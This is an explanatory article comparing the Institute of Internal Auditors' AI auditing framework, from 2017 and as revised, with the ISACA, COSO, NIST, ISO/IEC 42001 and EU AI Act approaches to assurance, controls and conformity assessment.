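# The Institute of Internal Auditors' AI Auditing Framework compared with ISACA, COSO, NIST, ISO and EU AI Act approaches

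## What an audit of AI is, and the first guidance, 2017 to 2021

In an audit of artificial intelligence (AI), someone who does not run the AI system examines how an organisation builds, buys, uses and controls it, and reports to the people in charge. The audit may cover a single model, such as one that scores loan applicants, or all the policies, data and staff around an organisation's AI. Three professional bodies wrote early guidance on these audits between 2017 and 2021.

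The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), founded in 1941, sets standards for auditors who work inside organisations. It has more than 265,000 members, according to the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). ISACA is an international association for people who audit, secure and govern information technology. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private-sector body that writes frameworks for risk management and internal control. Its sponsors are five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors, including the IIA. The main texts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Union followed from 2023.

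### Assurance, advice and the three lines

Assurance is an independent examiner's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria, meaning a standard, rule or policy. Without criteria, an auditor can describe a model but cannot judge whether it passes. Suppose a bank's policy requires staff to retest a loan model every quarter. The policy is the criterion, the test records are the evidence, and the auditor's conclusion about whether staff followed the policy is the assurance. The quarterly test is a control, which is a measure that keeps a risk within accepted limits.

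Internal auditors can give reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence, or limited assurance, which is lower and rests on less evidence. According to the IIA, the level they can give depends on the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. For the loan model, reading the policy and interviewing its owner might support limited assurance, while repeating a sample of the tests could support reasonable assurance.

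Internal auditors also advise management, for example on the design of a new control, without issuing an assurance conclusion. Advisory work can conflict with assurance, because an auditor who has run an activity will find it hard to judge it impartially. The IIA therefore expects internal auditors to make no management decisions and to decline to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for.

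External auditors give an opinion on an organisation's financial statements, so AI concerns them mainly where it affects those statements. In 2017 the IIA expected them to concentrate on outcomes, such as whether an algorithm that values assets had a material effect on the statements.

The IIA's Three Lines Model divides the roles inside an organisation. The first line runs the work and handles its risks day to day. The second line, made up of specialists in areas such as compliance, security and risk, supports and challenges the first. Both lines belong to management. Internal audit is the third line and checks independently, and a governing body, usually the board, oversees all three. At the bank, the data scientists and lending managers would own the loan model, a risk department would review it, and internal audit would examine whether both had done their jobs. The risk department's approval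 does not replace an internal audit because the department is part of management, however tough it is on the data scientists.

The IIA (2020) introduced the Three Lines Model as an update of its "Three Lines of Defense", the name used in the 2017 AI guidance. A new statement replaced the position paper on 8 July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the new statement addresses boards first, and internal audit remains the independent third line.

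### The IIA's framework of 2017

When the IIA took up AI, no regulation dealt exclusively with it. The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the first of three papers, gave internal auditors five tasks. Every audit department should include AI in its risk assessment. Auditors should advise on AI projects from the beginning if their organisation is exploring the technology, and give assurance on how management handles the reliability of algorithms and data if it already uses AI. They should also make sure someone is addressing the ethical issues, and they can give assurance on governance.

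That first paper had six components inside an overall AI strategy. In the second paper, the IIA rearranged them into three components with seven elements. People usually mean this second version when they refer to the 2017 framework.

| Component | Element | What auditors look at |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Cyber resilience | Whether the organisation can resist, react to and recover from attacks, including misuse of its own AI |
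| AI strategy | AI competencies | Whether staff know how AI works, can tell when results are off and can correct them |
| Governance | Data architecture and infrastructure | How people reach data, who owns it and how the organisation protects it from collection to destruction |
| Governance | Data quality | Whether the data behind the algorithms are complete, accurate and reliable |
| Governance | Measuring performance | Whether metrics tie AI to business objectives |
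| The human factor | Ethics | Unintended bias, and legal and responsible use of results |
| The human factor | The black box | Whether those responsible understand the algorithms and can explain them |

The IIA applied the scheme to Facebook, which had come under scrutiny partly because its tools let advertisers exclude certain races. Facebook announced three remedies in September 2017. The IIA placed clearer advertising policies and stricter enforcement under governance, additional human review of automated processes under ethics, and a programme for users to report abuses under measuring performance. The example illustrates the categories but does not test whether the remedies worked.

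For the testing, the IIA supplied tables that pair objectives with procedures. One data-quality objective is to provide assurance over the reliability of the algorithms and their underlying data. Auditors obtain a sample of the AI's raw input data. They then verify that the organisation has a method for comparing the AI's outcomes with real-world results, and that its policies require people to monitor, escalate and correct the differences. With the loan model, they might pull a few hundred applications as the model received them, ask for the bank's comparison of predicted and actual defaults, and trace who was told about the largest discrepancy and what they did. A related objective covers gaps in the data that affect decisions. The auditors review the metric reports and assess whether decision-makers received and considered an explanation of each material exception.

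An internal auditor without a degree in statistics could do most of this, but much of the procedure tests the bank's checking and only lightly tests the model itself. The IIA also set no limit on how far predictions may differ from outcomes before the auditor should object. That limit has to come from the bank's own policy, and if the policy contains none, the auditor has no standard for judging the evidence.

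Comparison with past outcomes can also miss risks, as an example in the IIA's third paper happens to illustrate. A borrower who has long paid on time looks like a low risk, but their ability to pay the mortgage may depend on tax benefits that are about to expire. The bank's comparison would not reveal the problem until borrowers defaulted.

The third paper covers ethics, the black box and performance, and its tables are less detailed. One ethics objective is to provide assurance that AI outcomes are "free from unintended biases". Reasonable assurance is never absolute, so no auditor should sign that statement as written. The procedure listed under it is to compare intended with actual results and, where they differ, determine whether bias is the cause. This comparison would miss a loan model that hits its target default rate exactly but turns down good borrowers from one group far too often.

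To address the black box problem, auditors interview the people responsible and verify that they can explain the underlying algorithms. Deep neural networks, which companies were already using in 2017, were hard to explain, but the IIA linked the problem to future machines that would understand others' feelings or be self-aware.

The framework also puts some strain on independence, because auditors are expected to attend AI project meetings and have a place on the senior management team, and later to give assurance on the results. The IIA says internal audit must not own, or be responsible for, implementing AI processes or setting AI performance metrics. That rule is workable, but a chief audit executive who attended project meetings for two years will need to show that the department's role stayed advisory.

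None of this guidance was binding. The IIA described its objectives and procedures as examples for auditors to adapt, not as a prescribed audit plan. The IIA's general professional standards did apply to audit engagements. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) records that their content has since moved into the new Global Internal Audit Standards.

In August 2023, after the arrival of generative AI, the IIA revisited the framework. Its brief, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution Part 2*, says the framework "remains largely relevant and useful" in most areas of internal audit. The brief follows the original six components and adds newer risks, such as copyright infringement in generated content and tampering with training data.

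The brief's most useful passage comes from Eric Wilson, an audit director at an energy company. A team at one of Wilson's former employers had linked data science, software robots and AI into one system, with a set of controls for each part. The team then realised it also needed controls over the whole system, including limits on how far the AI could modify the other parts. The 2017 tables contain no procedure for such system-wide controls. The brief carries modest weight as an assessment because the IIA was reviewing its own work with one named expert, and it labelled the result thought leadership, not formal guidance. The IIA released a revised framework in December 2023.

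### Auditing AI as information technology

ISACA published its white paper, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), about a year after the IIA's guidance, probably in late 2018. The paper has a 2018 copyright and cites an article from May of that year, and a newsletter notice dated 9 January 2019, ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), presented it to readers.

ISACA used COBIT 2019, its existing framework for governing information and technology across an organisation. COBIT has 40 objectives in five domains. The five governance objectives belong to the board and make up one domain, called "evaluate, direct and monitor". The other 35 are management objectives, in four domains that follow the course of the work: planning and organising (14), building and acquiring (11), delivering and supporting (6), and monitoring and assessing (4). Each objective is divided into numbered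 practices, and each practice has activities, example metrics, and inputs and outputs, so an auditor who picks a practice also gets a list of documents to request.

To audit AI this way, the auditor first defines the scope and objectives and considers the risks of the AI initiative. The auditor then lists each risk in a matrix with the control that addresses it, using COBIT to help identify both. ISACA's examples of risk are managerial, such as technology plans that do not match business needs or a governance structure in which nobody is accountable. The objectives it selected for AI include strategy and innovation, with practices such as analysing capability gaps and assessing the potential of emerging technologies.

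ISACA worked through one practice, DSS06.05, in detail. The practice requires an organisation to trace business information back to the event that produced it and to the people accountable for it. Its three activities are to capture the source information and the record of transactions, to define how long to keep them, and to dispose of them on schedule. ISACA proposed the practice to ensure that "AI activity audit trails provide sufficient information to understand" the rationale behind every AI decision.

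Those words are almost identical to an objective in the IIA's second paper, and ISACA listed all three IIA papers among its references. The fit with COBIT is looser. One example metric for DSS06.05 is the completeness of the transaction log. A bank could log every application, score and timestamp, reach 100 per cent, and still not know why the model refused anyone. ISACA also has the auditor ask whether the AI's decision seems appropriate given the inputs and the use case. That is the right question, but answering it requires a judgement about the model that the auditor cannot make from the log.

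ISACA named nine obstacles to auditing AI:

1. Frameworks and regulations specific to AI were immature.
2. Auditors had few precedents.
3. Experts disagreed about definitions.
4. AI systems varied widely.
5. The technology was still emerging.
6. Explicit guidance on auditing AI was lacking.
7. Organisations offered no strategic starting point, since most had no documented plan for AI.
8. The auditor might face a steep learning curve.
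9. Outsourcing created supplier risk, because knowledge of the system would scatter across several companies and might eventually disappear.

The paper mostly recommends what good technology auditors already do: adapt existing frameworks, involve all stakeholders, learn enough about the design to set the scope, bring in specialists, and document the architecture. For legal criteria, it points to existing laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and US rules on health records and fair lending, and treats them as sufficient until AI standards are available.

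The white paper's answer to the sixth obstacle was the most consequential. It says that auditors should concentrate on "controls and governance, not algorithms", and that model specialists should audit the algorithms. Auditors had taken the same approach to cloud computing, where nobody expected them to test every network protocol. A post on ISACA's blog went further, suggesting that auditors may do better without knowing the intricate details because they then keep the whole enterprise in view. The white paper, by contrast, describes a basic understanding of algorithms as beneficial.

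The division of labour makes sense at a bank that employs specialists to validate models. At a company without such specialists, nobody examines the model, and the auditor's report on governance may lead the board to think that somebody did. The cloud comparison is also weaker than it looks, because an auditor can check whether a network protocol conforms to its specification, but a loan model can work exactly as its builders intended and still treat people unfairly.

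### AI as a risk to the organisation's objectives

COSO approached AI from the board's point of view. In September 2021 it published *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), written by three people from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. The paper applies COSO's 2017 framework for enterprise risk management, the practice of handling all of an organisation's risks together and in light of its strategy. It goes through the framework's five components, which contain 20 principles, in turn. Many of its figures come from a 2020 Deloitte survey of companies that had adopted AI. The gaps reported in that survey deserve some caution because Deloitte sells advice on AI risk, but they show what Calagna, Cassidy and Park thought was missing.

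**Governance and culture.** An audit asks whether the board knows what AI the organisation has, and at what level of risk a senior executive must oversee it. The paper calls for clear rules for collecting, using and disposing of data, and a written statement of each algorithm's purpose. Only about 26 per cent of the surveyed companies had a single executive responsible for AI risk.

**Strategy and objective-setting.** Management should decide which uses of AI serve the organisation's strategy and how much risk to accept for them. It should set performance and risk indicators, with tolerance levels, while the algorithm is in development, so that it has a baseline for later. Management also needs a list of the organisation's AI systems, which about 34 per cent of the surveyed companies kept.

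**Performance.** Management assesses how serious each risk is and decides how to respond. A model that picks the next song needs less attention than one that sets the terms of an insurance policy. Management can accept a risk, avoid it, reduce it, share it, or pursue more of it for a better return. The paper's example of sharing is outsourcing the development or monitoring of models to specialists, though ISACA lists outsourcing as one of its nine obstacles.

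**Review and revision** covers what has changed since the last review, since algorithms shift as they take in new data and regulations change too. The paper warned that leaving out race and gender may not be enough to prevent bias. This component also gives internal audit its role as an independent reviewer in the third line.

**Information, communication and reporting** covers who learns about the results and how soon. The paper proposed a single AI risk report for executives and the board, and a communications plan for when something goes wrong.

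In its section on performance, the paper described a series of reviews that run from the data through the model to its behaviour after deployment. In the model review, testers analyse the algorithm's form and parameters and run it on real data to look for hidden bias. They also check whether a harmless-looking variable stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can for race. Although the paper was written for executives, it described a closer examination of the algorithm than ISACA advised its auditors to make. About 40 per cent of the surveyed companies conducted internal audits and testing of their AI.

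Calagna and colleagues also drew on Deloitte's list of what makes AI trustworthy, which includes fairness, transparency, reliability and privacy. This list is the closest the paper comes to criteria for assessing a model, but the Journal of Accountancy described it as proprietary and nonauthoritative. An auditor could use it only if the organisation had adopted it. The paper ends with five steps for management, from creating a governance structure to setting thresholds that trigger an early review of a model. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) later turned the approach into internal control practices.

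### Three starting points

The IIA started from the auditor's task, and an auditor who follows its framework carries out an engagement with objectives, procedures and a report. ISACA started from the governance of technology, so an audit that follows its guidance produces a matrix of risks and controls and an assessment of whether the controls work. COSO started from the organisation's objectives and the risks to them. Its paper is for the people whose work the auditors will later examine, and following it produces a risk programme but no assurance conclusion.

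The three complement each other, despite their separate origins. If the bank's management had followed COSO's paper, its auditors would find the inventory of models, named executive and thresholds for each metric that they look for under the IIA's procedures. They could use COBIT to identify which records to request.

A bank that had done none of this would be harder to audit, because all three bodies let the organisation decide how accurate or fair a model had to be. In 2021, an auditor judging whether the loan model was fair enough had to find the threshold in the bank's own policies or in laws written with human lenders in mind.

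## NIST's framework, ISO's standard and the EU's law, from 2023

Over the next few years, auditors gained three sets of criteria from outside their organisations. NIST released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. That December, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a standard against which outside bodies can certify an organisation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with fines for companies that break it. None of the three specifies a figure for how accurate or fair a model must be, but they differ considerably in how much pressure they put on an organisation to set one.

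### NIST's voluntary framework

A 2020 US law directed NIST to write its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The first part describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, respectful of privacy, and fair. The second part covers what an organisation should do, under four functions that NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

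| Function | Subcategories | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and deals with supplier risk |
| Map | 18 | Records what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm |
| Measure | 22 | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time |
| Manage | 13 | Decides which risks to treat first, treats them and prepares for incidents |

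Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to one system at a time.

The subcategories are short, and the practical advice is in a companion Playbook. Measure 2.11, for example, is a single sentence under which the organisation evaluates the fairness and bias issues it found under Map and documents the results. In outline, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would follow the Playbook by working out what harm the tool could do, such as denying people interviews or working badly for applicants with foreign qualifications, and identifying the groups at risk, including overlapping ones such as older women. It would measure the harm with a general fairness metric, where one suits, and with metrics it develops together with the people affected. It would also check false positive and false negative rates and search the data for features that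 stand in for group membership.

The choice of metric can decide the result. The Playbook's metrics include demographic parity, under which the tool should recommend the same share of each group, and equalized odds, under which it should make errors at the same rates for each group. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants meet the employer's requirements. A tool that recommended exactly those people would satisfy equalized odds, since it made no errors, but would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. NIST leaves the company to choose the metric and, like the earlier guidance, to set the limit.

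NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, according to the agency's overview page. NIST issues no certificate for it, so a company that calls itself "NIST-compliant" is vouching for itself. Auditors can still use the framework as criteria once an organisation adopts it as policy. The IIA drew on the framework when it revised its guidance in late 2023.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The profile covers 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), breaches of privacy, copyright problems and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also adds actions to the framework's subcategories. Those under Measure 2.11 include testing for bias with standard sets of questions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A tester might submit the same CV under two names and compare the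 resulting summaries.

NIST is revising the framework but had issued no new version by August 2026. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan does not specifically mention fairness testing, so the future of Measure 2.11 is unclear. An organisation that has written the framework into its policies would do well to name the version. NIST is also extending the framework by sector, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

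### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. A management system is the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation pursues its objectives in one area. The standard has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to either will recognise most of it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

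Clause 4 requires the organisation to decide which parts of its work the system covers and whether it acts as a developer, supplier or user of AI. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. Clause 7 covers resources, skills and documents. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at intervals. Clause 9 requires measurement, an internal audit and a management review, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct any problems found.

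Either a company's internal audit department or a trained colleague from another team can do the audit under clause 9. The standard requires objectivity and impartiality, but not a third line that reports to the board, which the IIA would require.

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings, including policies, data, customers and suppliers. The organisation chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds others where the annex falls short. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. A company that only buys finished AI tools might exclude the controls on design and development, in which case an auditor should check whether its staff ever retrain a model. Two companies with the same certificate can have quite different statements, so a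 customer should ask to see the statement too.

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies, whose auditors work in two stages. They first read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the system works as described. The organisation must correct any serious failure, such as having no internal audit, before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full recertification audit before it expires.

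The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope. It does not show that a given model is accurate, safe or fair. One Annex A control, for example, requires the organisation to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. At the hiring-software company, the certifier would check that criteria exist and, for a sample of models, that staff applied them. If the company had decided that a 20-point gap between men and women was acceptable, and had documented its reasons, it could meet the control. The certifier might well challenge the impact assessment behind that decision, but the standard sets no maximum gap. A company can also limit the scope to one product line and leave out its riskiest system.

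The quality of a certificate depends on who issues it. For the first year and a half, certifiers worked under ISO's general rules for certifying management systems, with no published standard specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for what a certifier's auditors must know about AI and how the certifier determines the length of an audit. National accreditation bodies, which supervise certifiers, can check them against the new standard. It makes it more likely that the auditor reading the validation records understands them, though the audit is still an audit of the management system. Buyers have less information for judging the certifier behind an earlier certificate, though the certificate itself is not necessarily worse.

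### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Assessment under the EU's law, by contrast, focuses on the individual system. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, shows through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, has other duties but does not carry out this assessment. The provider's assessment process has eight steps.

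1. The provider classifies the system. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product, as it does for many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, and so is a bank's loan model. A provider may conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must then document that conclusion and register the system anyway. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission has released draft guidelines on how to classify systems.
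2. The provider builds the system to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also sets up a quality management system under Article 17. The Act contains no numerical limits, but the provider has to test against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.
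3. The provider compiles a technical file, which has to demonstrate compliance and give authorities enough information to check it. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.
4. The provider or a notified body carries out the assessment. Which of them does so depends on the kind of system, as the table below sets out.
5. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for compliance, and keeps it for ten years.
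6. It applies the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. For software the marking can be digital.
7. It registers most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market.
8. After sale, it collects data on how the system performs, under a written plan, and reports serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The Commission owes providers guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027. A substantial modification to the system sends the provider back to step 4.

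| Kind of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider, through internal control |
| Biometrics, where the provider has applied harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

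The Act uses "internal control" to name a procedure that has little to do with internal control in COSO's sense. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. This is self-assessment rather than assurance, and for most stand-alone systems nobody outside the provider has to look at the system before it goes on sale. Authorities can still demand the file and order a system off the market, and a breach of the provider's obligations can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require a provider's internal auditors to examine the self-assessment, but they could usefully do so before anyone signs the declaration.

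For regulated products, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the provider to follow the product's existing assessment procedure and adds the AI requirements to that assessment. Notified bodies that already assess such products may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. To use this option for a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

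### Why the dates moved

The amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, those in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The legislators justified the postponement by saying that the standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 for standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*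 (2026).

A provider can comply without any harmonised standard by showing directly that its system meets the Act. But the missing standards made compliance more expensive and left each provider to guess what an authority would accept. The Regulation's argument is largely about those costs.

The delay also widens an exemption. If a provider puts at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of other systems now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even though the software needs regular correction.

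### Whether an ISO certificate shows compliance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not legally count as evidence that a company complies with the AI Act, though companies sometimes treat it that way. The Act attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities have to prove that the provider does not comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, on quality management.

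The Commission requested EN 18286 because, in its view, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The draft, prEN 18286, went out for comment on 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

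The two standards have different users and aims. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, while CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own AI objectives and can justify leaving out controls. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the law. A provider cannot omit a legal obligation from its system by justifying the omission in a statement of applicability.

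A company with an ISO certificate will already have risk assessments, document control and internal audits that it can reuse under Article 17. It would still need, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, a procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities, and monitoring after sale that meets the Act's terms. It would also need a technical file and a conformity assessment for each high-risk system, which ISO certification does not replace.

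Even EN 18286 covers only Article 17, on quality management. A company could run an exemplary quality management system and still sell a hiring tool that fails the requirements on data or accuracy. The legal texts also differ on how far the presumption of conformity extends. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which do not include quality management. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for requirements and obligations in the sections that contain Articles 8 to 27. The broader reading fits the Commission's decision to cite EN 18286, but a provider's lawyers may want to read both texts.

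Providers are still waiting for standards that cover the rest of the Act's requirements. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported the status of the main drafts in July.

| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Open for public comment until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Open for public comment until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Open for public comment until 20 August |
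| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Public comment over, drafters working through the replies |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, public comment expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, public comment expected in September |

All of the standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's briefing. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop them, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The draft on bias, where a provider would look first for help with a fairness threshold, had not reached public comment by July.

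## The IIA's revised framework, from December 2023

The IIA released the revised framework with an online AI Knowledge Center and two beginners' guides, according to its *IIA Launches an AI Knowledge Center*. The framework already had four parts when IIA Netherlands' *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024) introduced it to Dutch members that January. The current edition, from September 2024, keeps those four parts and is openly available in Portuguese as the IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*. The IIA (2024) lists changes including more material on generative AI and closer ties to risk management and board oversight.

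The IIA also reorganised the framework by who is responsible. In 2017 it had sorted the material by subject, such as data quality or ethics.

### Four parts and three domains

Part 1 covers the history and types of AI, Part 2 an auditor's first steps, Part 3 the framework itself, and Part 4 a checklist and glossary. The three domains in Part 3 follow the Three Lines Model.

| Domain | Place in the Three Lines Model | Main work |
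|---|---|---|
| Governance | Governing body | Oversees the AI strategy and checks that it fits the organisation's values and appetite for risk |
| Management | First and second lines | Sets policies, trains staff, runs and tests AI projects, and identifies and treats their risks |
| Internal audit | Third line | Gives assurance on that work, or advises on it |

The governance and management domains describe work that auditors do not do. The IIA includes them as a baseline that auditors can advise management to move towards or judge management against. Organisations new to AI may mainly want advice, while those with established processes are more likely to want assurance.

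Parts of the baseline are specific enough to test. For example, database administrators, who oversee the data that go into an algorithm, should not be able to change the algorithm. An auditor can check this by comparing the access lists for the data and the algorithm. Management should also define each project's data needs, legal requirements, measures of success, and tests before and after launch. Other parts are much vaguer. The IIA lists 16 desirable attributes of AI, including fairness, accuracy and explainability, but gives no measure for any of them.

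### The first steps

An auditor starts by reading the organisation's AI policies, strategic plan, recent board reports and notes from risk assessments. The auditor also reads outside sources, including NIST's framework and British guidelines on developing AI securely.

The auditor then conducts interviews, which the IIA suggests opening by asking how the organisation is using AI. If there is a data science team, the auditor asks which algorithms are running, what data they use, what their limits are and which controls are in place. If nobody is sure whether the organisation uses AI, the IT department is a good place to start. The auditor also asks executives whether there is an AI strategy, who is responsible for AI risk, and how they involve the board.

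The auditor then reviews management's inventory of AI uses, or helps to create one. For each use, the inventory should record the purpose, the tool, the users, the manager, the risks and who oversees it. Management should update the inventory often. Interviews can easily miss an employee who pastes customer letters into a public chatbot, so a short inventory may only mean that few people reported their AI use.

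With the inventory in hand, the auditor looks more closely at four areas:

- **Data.** Which data does each system use, and are they complete, accurate and valid?
- **Access.** Who can change the data? Someone who alters the inputs can alter the result.
- **Vendors.** If an outside company stores or processes the data, the organisation should obtain its SOC report, in which an independent assessor evaluates the vendor's controls. The contract should give the organisation a right to audit.
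- **Cybersecurity.** The controls include encryption, intrusion detection, logs of security events, regular penetration tests and staff training on phishing.

Most of this is ordinary IT auditing, which helps a department that has never audited AI. But the cybersecurity list would suit almost any business application and includes no attacks specific to AI, such as instructions hidden in a document that a chatbot will read.

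### The black box and the checklist

In 2017 the IIA had auditors verify that the people responsible for an algorithm could explain it. The revised framework allows for cases where nobody can, and gives auditors and risk managers three steps for handling them. The IIA illustrates the steps with a vendor that will not give details of the data used to train its algorithm.

1. Identify what is missing and tell people. The organisation records the lack of information about the training data and discloses it as a potential risk.
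2. Assess the possible effects and keep the board informed. When several biased results suggest a problem with the training data, the auditors update the board.
3. Advise on how to reduce the risk. The organisation decides to move to a vendor with better documentation.

These steps are practical for a customer that cannot see inside the product, and they keep the gap from being documented and then forgotten. They work less well for deep learning models that even their developers cannot fully explain, because the next vendor may have the same problem. In the example, the board gets its update only after biased results have appeared. A bank could find such results earlier by running test applications through the model before using it on customers.

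The checklist in Part 4 has roughly 70 items, with a column for the status or result of each. They include the following:

- Consider adding a question about AI to the policy on managing vendors.
- Develop an acceptable-use policy that is mandatory for all employees.
- Ensure that users' access to AI matches their job duties.
- Ensure that reports disclose unintended or negative results.
- Create an inventory of current and planned uses of AI.
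- Verify how the organisation tests AI, before and after deployment, to ensure that it meets its objectives and is free from bias.

Most of the checklist's items are tasks for management, and only a handful near the end begin with "verify". One item is to define which executives are responsible for overseeing AI. An auditor who did that would be making a management decision, so the auditor has to turn the item into a question first. The checklist also lacks the testing procedures that the IIA set beside each objective in 2017. It repeats the old absolute standard for bias and leaves the auditor to work out how to test for bias. The checklist is better suited to planning an audit than to carrying one out, and the IIA calls it a quick-start guide and tells auditors to adapt it.

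### What it takes from the other frameworks

The IIA names COBIT and COSO as examples of frameworks that an organisation can use to assess its internal controls. For managing AI risk, it singles out NIST's framework. It only refers to these frameworks and does not match its checklist items to NIST subcategories, so an auditor who wants that mapping has to work it out.

The framework does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. That is understandable for the first edition, since ISO and the IEC published their standard in the same month and the EU had not yet adopted its law. The September 2024 edition came after both, but the dated works in its bibliography are all from 2023 or earlier. Under one checklist item, the organisation defines the legal requirements for each AI project. A European bank with a loan model should identify the Act at that step, if its legal department knows about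 the law.

In *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026), the research firm Gartner advises auditors to combine frameworks. It suggests NIST for identifying risks, ISO/IEC 42001 for operational controls, ISACA for audit methods, COSO for enterprise risk and COBIT for IT governance, but does not list the IIA's framework.

### How much assurance auditors can give

The IIA is inconsistent about how much assurance internal auditors can give. Early in Part 3, it says that they will probably be able to give only limited assurance, because AI is complex and changes quickly. Later in Part 3 it refers to reasonable assurance, and on its web page it says that the framework "emphasizes reasonable assurance".

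The passages are partly about different things. In Part 3, the IIA explains reasonable assurance for internal control as a high but not absolute probability that controls will reduce the risks. That describes what a bank's controls can achieve, whereas limited assurance describes how far an auditor's evidence goes. But the IIA then tells auditors to apply the same logic to their own work on AI, so some of the conflict remains.

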